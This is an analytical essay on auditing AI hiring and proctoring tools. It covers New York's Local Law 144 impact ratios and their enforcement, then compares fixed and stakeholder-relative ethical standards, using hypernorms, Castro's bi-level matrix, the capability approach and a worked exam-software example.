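Say a tool selects 90 of 200 Black applicants, or 45%, and the most selected group has a rate of 50%. The published ratio is 0.90. Another 50 applicants left the race question blank. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the true rate would be 90/250, or 36%, and the ratio 0.72. If it had instead selected all 50, the rate would be 56%, higher than any other group's. Gerchick and colleagues accept that such extremes are unlikely, but at the lower extreme, 70% of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

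The ratio also doesn't measure whether a tool can identify good workers. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 for every large group. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, therefore want auditors to examine the assumption behind each tool and where that assumption came from. They tried this on four products, including one that infers personality from applicants' LinkedIn and Twitter profiles. That product relies on the assumption that personality is stable and predicts job performance. If the assumption is wrong, the tool is useless to the employer and arbitrary towards applicants, even if its selection rates are equal.

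Under federal employment law, a gap between groups raises a suspicion, which the employer can answer by showing that the test measures what the job requires. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes a trucking company that rejected women because of a test it could not connect to the work, although many of them had already driven trucks successfully. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a federal agency that Burrows has chaired, won them a settlement in 2021. New York's law requires the gap to be measured but does not require the inquiry into job relevance that should follow.

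### What employers published

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing documents do not show that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software. Two companies can use the same tool, but only one may need an audit because it gives the tool's score more weight than any other factor.

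Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and by November 2024 had found 116, in 44 reports. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with an earlier finding they cite from the students' project, that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8, because a single low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%. Those 386 ratios came from 13 reports, about 30 each. If every ratio had an independent 4% chance of being low, about 70% of reports would contain at least one low ratio. A law that failed an audit for a single low ratio would therefore discourage auditors from reporting on more groups than they had to.

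Some of the audits contained little information about real hiring. The rules permit invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. In some cases, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results contained no information about the tool. The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers. Reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and others seemed to share some results, so a JetBlue applicant could not learn how JetBlue's use of the software affected people like her.

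### What a fixed measure gains

Despite these faults, the ratio is easy to check, because a reader needs only two counts for each group. Gerchick and colleagues could combine the work of 11 auditors in one dataset because every auditor had to report the same statistic. Nobody could do that with 11 Ethical Matrices, the grids of stakeholders and concerns that O'Neil's firm used for HireVue.

Checking also takes little effort. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their auditing firm, Eticas, built to run the law's tests. They have a commercial interest in such audits, but they also list problems with the law's choice of groups, metrics and data, and call its tests a minimum.

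When regulators fix the measure, the employer commissioning the audit can't ask for a more flattering one either. But the employer can still influence which records the auditor sees, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Auditors applied even the formula differently. By definition no ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. A regulator who wants repeatable results has to specify the data and the comparison group as well as the formula.

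### Faults of the measure and faults of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department had found one problem when it examined 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

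The department's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the task (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). After the Comptroller's review, the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about. Timko and Schmidt's firm conducts these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, though their account of the figures matches DLA Piper's.

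Enforcement may now improve. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a data analysis division. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

If every employer the law covers published a correct audit and the department checked them all, the lost complaints, the missing reports and the invalid ratios above 1 would disappear. But the measure itself would still have faults that more inspectors could not fix. The median would not show who gets into the top 20, disabled applicants would be absent from the tables, and a tool that chose at random would look excellent.

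The law's scope is flawed because it lets employers decide whether the law applies to them. This also gives them a reason to stay silent. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and notes that publishing a ratio could lead to a discrimination claim that costs the company much more.

### A number can lose its backing

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) explains that the city modelled its calculation on federal guidelines. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on unequal outcomes are unconstitutional because they press employers to discriminate by race to keep outcomes equal. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face claims over unequal outcomes.

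Burrows replies that the law forbids only unjustified disparities. An employer may keep a requirement that is necessary for the job if no less discriminatory alternative exists. This answers the department's argument as a matter of law, but a cautious employer might still adjust its hiring to stay above 0.8, the number officials use to decide whom to investigate, to avoid having to justify itself.

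The dispute also shows that the 0.8 cutoff is a convention and doesn't mark a real boundary between fair and unfair ratios. A minimum that people in many places have reason to accept would need a more durable basis than one government's rule of thumb, and several philosophers have tried to identify one.

### Hypernorms and moral free space

In the 1990s, the American business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee worked on this problem as it arises for companies that operate in many countries. In their theory, a community such as a country, an industry or a firm has "moral free space" in which to set its own norms. A local norm binds members if most of them accept and follow it, they are free to object and to leave, and the norm is compatible with hypernorms, principles so basic that they serve to judge all other norms.

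Donaldson and Dunfee identify hypernorms by looking for signs that people around the world already recognise them. Their book *Ties That Bind* (1999) lists eleven kinds of evidence, including the laws of many countries, the teachings of major religions and the standards of global industries. If two or more kinds support a principle, they presume it is a hypernorm, though critics may rebut that presumption. A ban on racial discrimination in hiring would easily qualify, but the 0.8 threshold would not, so the theory places it in moral free space, where Illinois and New York can differ.

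The freedom to leave matters for ethics assessments. Amsterdam's welfare claimants were not free to leave, which weakens the city's appeal to its own norms and makes the fixed minimum more important.

One objection is that the original dispute returns when someone has to decide which principles are hypernorms. Two kinds of evidence out of eleven is a low bar, and in 1800 laws and religious authorities in many countries supported the subordination of women. Donaldson and Dunfee can reply that the evidence creates only a presumption. A critic may still show that a widely recognised norm is wrong, because wide recognition suggests that a principle is sound but does not make it sound.

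That reply is correct, but it still leaves moral argument to settle the contested cases. The theory does narrow the area of dispute. Two assessors who can't agree on whether cameras in bedrooms are tolerable may well agree that nobody should wait longer for a mark because of her skin colour, and they can enforce that rule while they argue about the rest.

### A matrix with two levels

Castro's bi-level ethical matrix (2025) applies the same division to auditing by separating fixed requirements from local judgements. In an ordinary matrix, a rights violation and a mild inconvenience can both appear as red cells, and a client may hope that enough green cells will make up for either. If the auditor checks the fixed requirements first, stakeholders' concerns can affect only the choice among systems that meet them.

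Splitting the grid into two levels does not by itself determine what goes into the upper one. An auditor could fill it with national law, charter rights or hypernorms, and each choice would set a different minimum. A sceptic could therefore object that the split only moves the argument about whose values count to an earlier stage that fewer people scrutinise.

An auditor who sets the upper level alone could tailor it to a client's product. A regulator can reduce this risk by setting the upper level for everyone, in public and before any results are in, because it is much harder to tailor a requirement to a product when nobody yet knows how the product will score. An auditor who works without such a regulator can at least publish the upper level before testing starts.

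A requirement that nothing can outweigh can also block a system that would do a lot of good. Suppose a hospital's warning system would save 30 lives a year but has a ratio of 0.79 on some measure of equal treatment. A strict floor at 0.8 would forbid it. The upper level should therefore contain only requirements that people would want to keep even when they rule out large benefits, and a precise threshold will rarely be one of them. A threshold may work better as a trigger, so that a ratio of 0.79 obliges the hospital to investigate the gap and look for a fairer version before it can use the system.

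### Capabilities as the minimum

In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) base their minimum on a theory of what people need for a decent life. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum argue for judging policies by what people are actually able to do and be, which they call capabilities. Someone who fasts and someone who starves eat equally little, but only the first could choose to eat. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, and affiliation with other people. She argues that a life lacking even one of them falls short of human dignity, so a government must secure an acceptable level of all ten for everyone and may not trade one against another.

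The approach leaves room for local judgement because the same object helps people in some conditions and not in others. A bicycle greatly extends what a person can do in the Netherlands but adds little in a desert. Ratti and Graves call these conditions conversion factors, a term from the capability literature, and want auditors to ask which of them a system's designers have assumed. An American health algorithm, for instance, used patients' past spending to estimate how ill they were. That worked only for people with good access to care, and it made Black patients look healthier than equally sick white patients.

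Their proposed audit has four steps:

1. The developers document how they built the system.
2. Software searches the documents for passages that involve conversion factors.
3. Ethicists or social scientists inside the company interpret what it finds.
4. They discuss changes with the developers.

Ratti and Graves give the example of a company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to choose the recipients. Developers might assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, which would exclude many people in insecure housing. They might also discard badly scanned medical records because these are laborious to clean, although such records may come from the poorest districts. An impact ratio could show that a group was selected less often, but not that the assumption about freezers was a cause.

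The audit is internal, however, so the company that wants to launch the system also employs the people who judge it, which would make the audit a poor substitute for outside inspection. Ratti and Graves intend it to go beyond what the law requires, to get developers to think.

A critic could ask why one American philosopher's list should bind a hospital in Jakarta. Nussbaum replies that the list is open to revision, leaves each society to specify the details, and could gain an overlapping consensus among people of different religions. It also protects the ability to choose without prescribing the choice, so a believer can still choose to fast.

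This answers the charge of imposing a way of life fairly well, but it is less useful as a guide to auditing. Ratti and Graves admit that the threshold for each capability is unclear. They suggest that a developer could aim to ensure that everyone gets one nutritious meal a day, which an inspector could verify. But the idea of dignity doesn't determine whether the minimum should be one meal or two. Philosophy can justify having a minimum for health, but a legislature or regulator will normally have to set its level.

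### What auditors and regulators need

The choice between fixed and stakeholder-relative standards looks different once one asks what each does for the people who have to use it.

| Need | Fixed standard | Stakeholder-relative standard |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable results | good, if the rule also fixes the data and comparison group | poor, since auditors may consult different people |
| Enforceability | an inspector can point to a breach | it is hard to prove that an auditor weighed badly |
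| Fit to context | poor | good |
| Protection of minorities | strong for the groups it names | can discover other groups, but may outweigh them |
| Resistance to capture by the client | the client must influence the rule or the data | the client can influence every stage |
| Cost | low for each audit | high, because every use needs interviews |

Both types of standard are open to capture. Gerchick and colleagues cite research finding that industry lobbying shaped how Local Law 144 defines the tools it covers, as well as its narrow choice of groups. But lobbying on a rule happens once and partly in public, and opponents can take part. When HireVue and its auditor decided between them which concerns were most pressing, opponents had no chance to object.

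Combining the two standards matters most in the row on minorities. The interviews revealed that applicants with speech disorders found HireVue's recordings disconcerting. New York's table could not have shown this because it has no row for them. But an interview does not oblige a company to act, whereas a group with its own row in a mandatory table can point to a figure that the employer had to publish.

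Regulators should fix whatever has to be the same everywhere: the minimum list of groups, the formula, how to report missing data, who counts as an independent auditor, and where to file the result. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public repository that holds audits in a standard format and keeps old ones available. This would cost little and save researchers hundreds of hours. Regulators should also decide which tools the rule covers, instead of leaving that to employers.

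Auditors are better placed to find out which other groups and harms matter in a given use, whether the tool measures anything relevant, and how the employer applies its scores. Auditors will differ in these judgements. The regulator can require them to give a written reason for each one and to consult affected people, without dictating the conclusion.

### The exam software on two levels

The exam software shows how the fixed minimum and local judgement fit together. It wrongly flags 4% of honest students with lighter skin and 8% of those with darker skin.

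Suppose regulators in both countries have adopted the same minimum standard. A university may not film people at home if a less intrusive method would work. The lowest wrongful-flag rate among the groups must be at least 80% of the highest. The university must also obey national law.

In Country A, the software fails the first requirement because students can walk to a hall. No survey of students could change that, and neither can parliament's approval of remote supervision, which satisfies only the requirement to obey the law. The assessor might make an exception for a student whose disability prevents her from travelling to a hall. She would still need software that met the second requirement, and this version does not, because 4% is only half of 8%.

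Country B's distant students have no milder alternative, so filming them can pass the first requirement. Students who live near a hall should use it instead. The rule also protects the younger brother who shares a student's bedroom. Since the university can blur everyone except the student in the clips that staff review, it must do so. National law forbids companies to store images of faces, so the university would have to keep the clips on its own computers, if its lawyers confirm that the law allows this.

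The unequal error rates still need fixing. Suppose the maker traces most of the gap to the step that matches faces to identity photographs, and replaces it with a check by staff. In a new test on 10,000 honest students from each group, the software wrongly flags 400 with lighter skin and 450 with darker skin. The ratio of 0.89 passes the 0.8 minimum, though with only 1,000 students in each group, the same percentages would leave a considerable chance that the true ratio was below it. But the repaired version catches only 60% of cheats, down from 75%.

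Only now does the assessor consult people in Country B, and she tells them the new error rates first. Students who live far away want remote exams to continue. Those whom the old version flagged mind the two-week wait most, because some missed deadlines for jobs. Employers, who remember the scandal over paid impersonators, want the university to catch more cheats. The assessor then compares the options for 1,000 students, of whom 20 would cheat and half of the rest have darker skin:

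| Option | Cheats caught | Honest students delayed | Students who drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam halls only | 16 | 0 | 150 |
| Remote exams without supervision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repaired software, two-week review | 12 | 42, for two weeks | 0 |
| Repaired software, three-day review | 12 | 42, for three days | 0 |

The original software would have caught 15 cheats and delayed about 59 honest students, but the floor has already excluded it.

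The assessor recommends the last option because a student who cannot sit her exams loses her degree, whereas an employer who hires a cheat can discover and correct the mistake. The faster review needs more staff, which seems a reasonable expense to protect 42 people who did nothing wrong. Another assessor might think that a degree nobody trusts is worth little to any student, and recommend halls with grants for travel and lodging. The fixed minimum doesn't settle that disagreement, so the university's elected senate, which includes students, decides.

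In her report on Country B, she could then call the repaired software acceptable for students who live too far from a hall, as long as staff review every flag within three days and blur other people in the clips. She would state that the regulator set the error limit and the filming rule, that students' accounts determined how much the delay counted, and that the senate chose remote exams over halls against employers' advice. An employer can then challenge the senate's choice without disputing the error rates, and a student with darker skin can demand a new test without having to win a vote.
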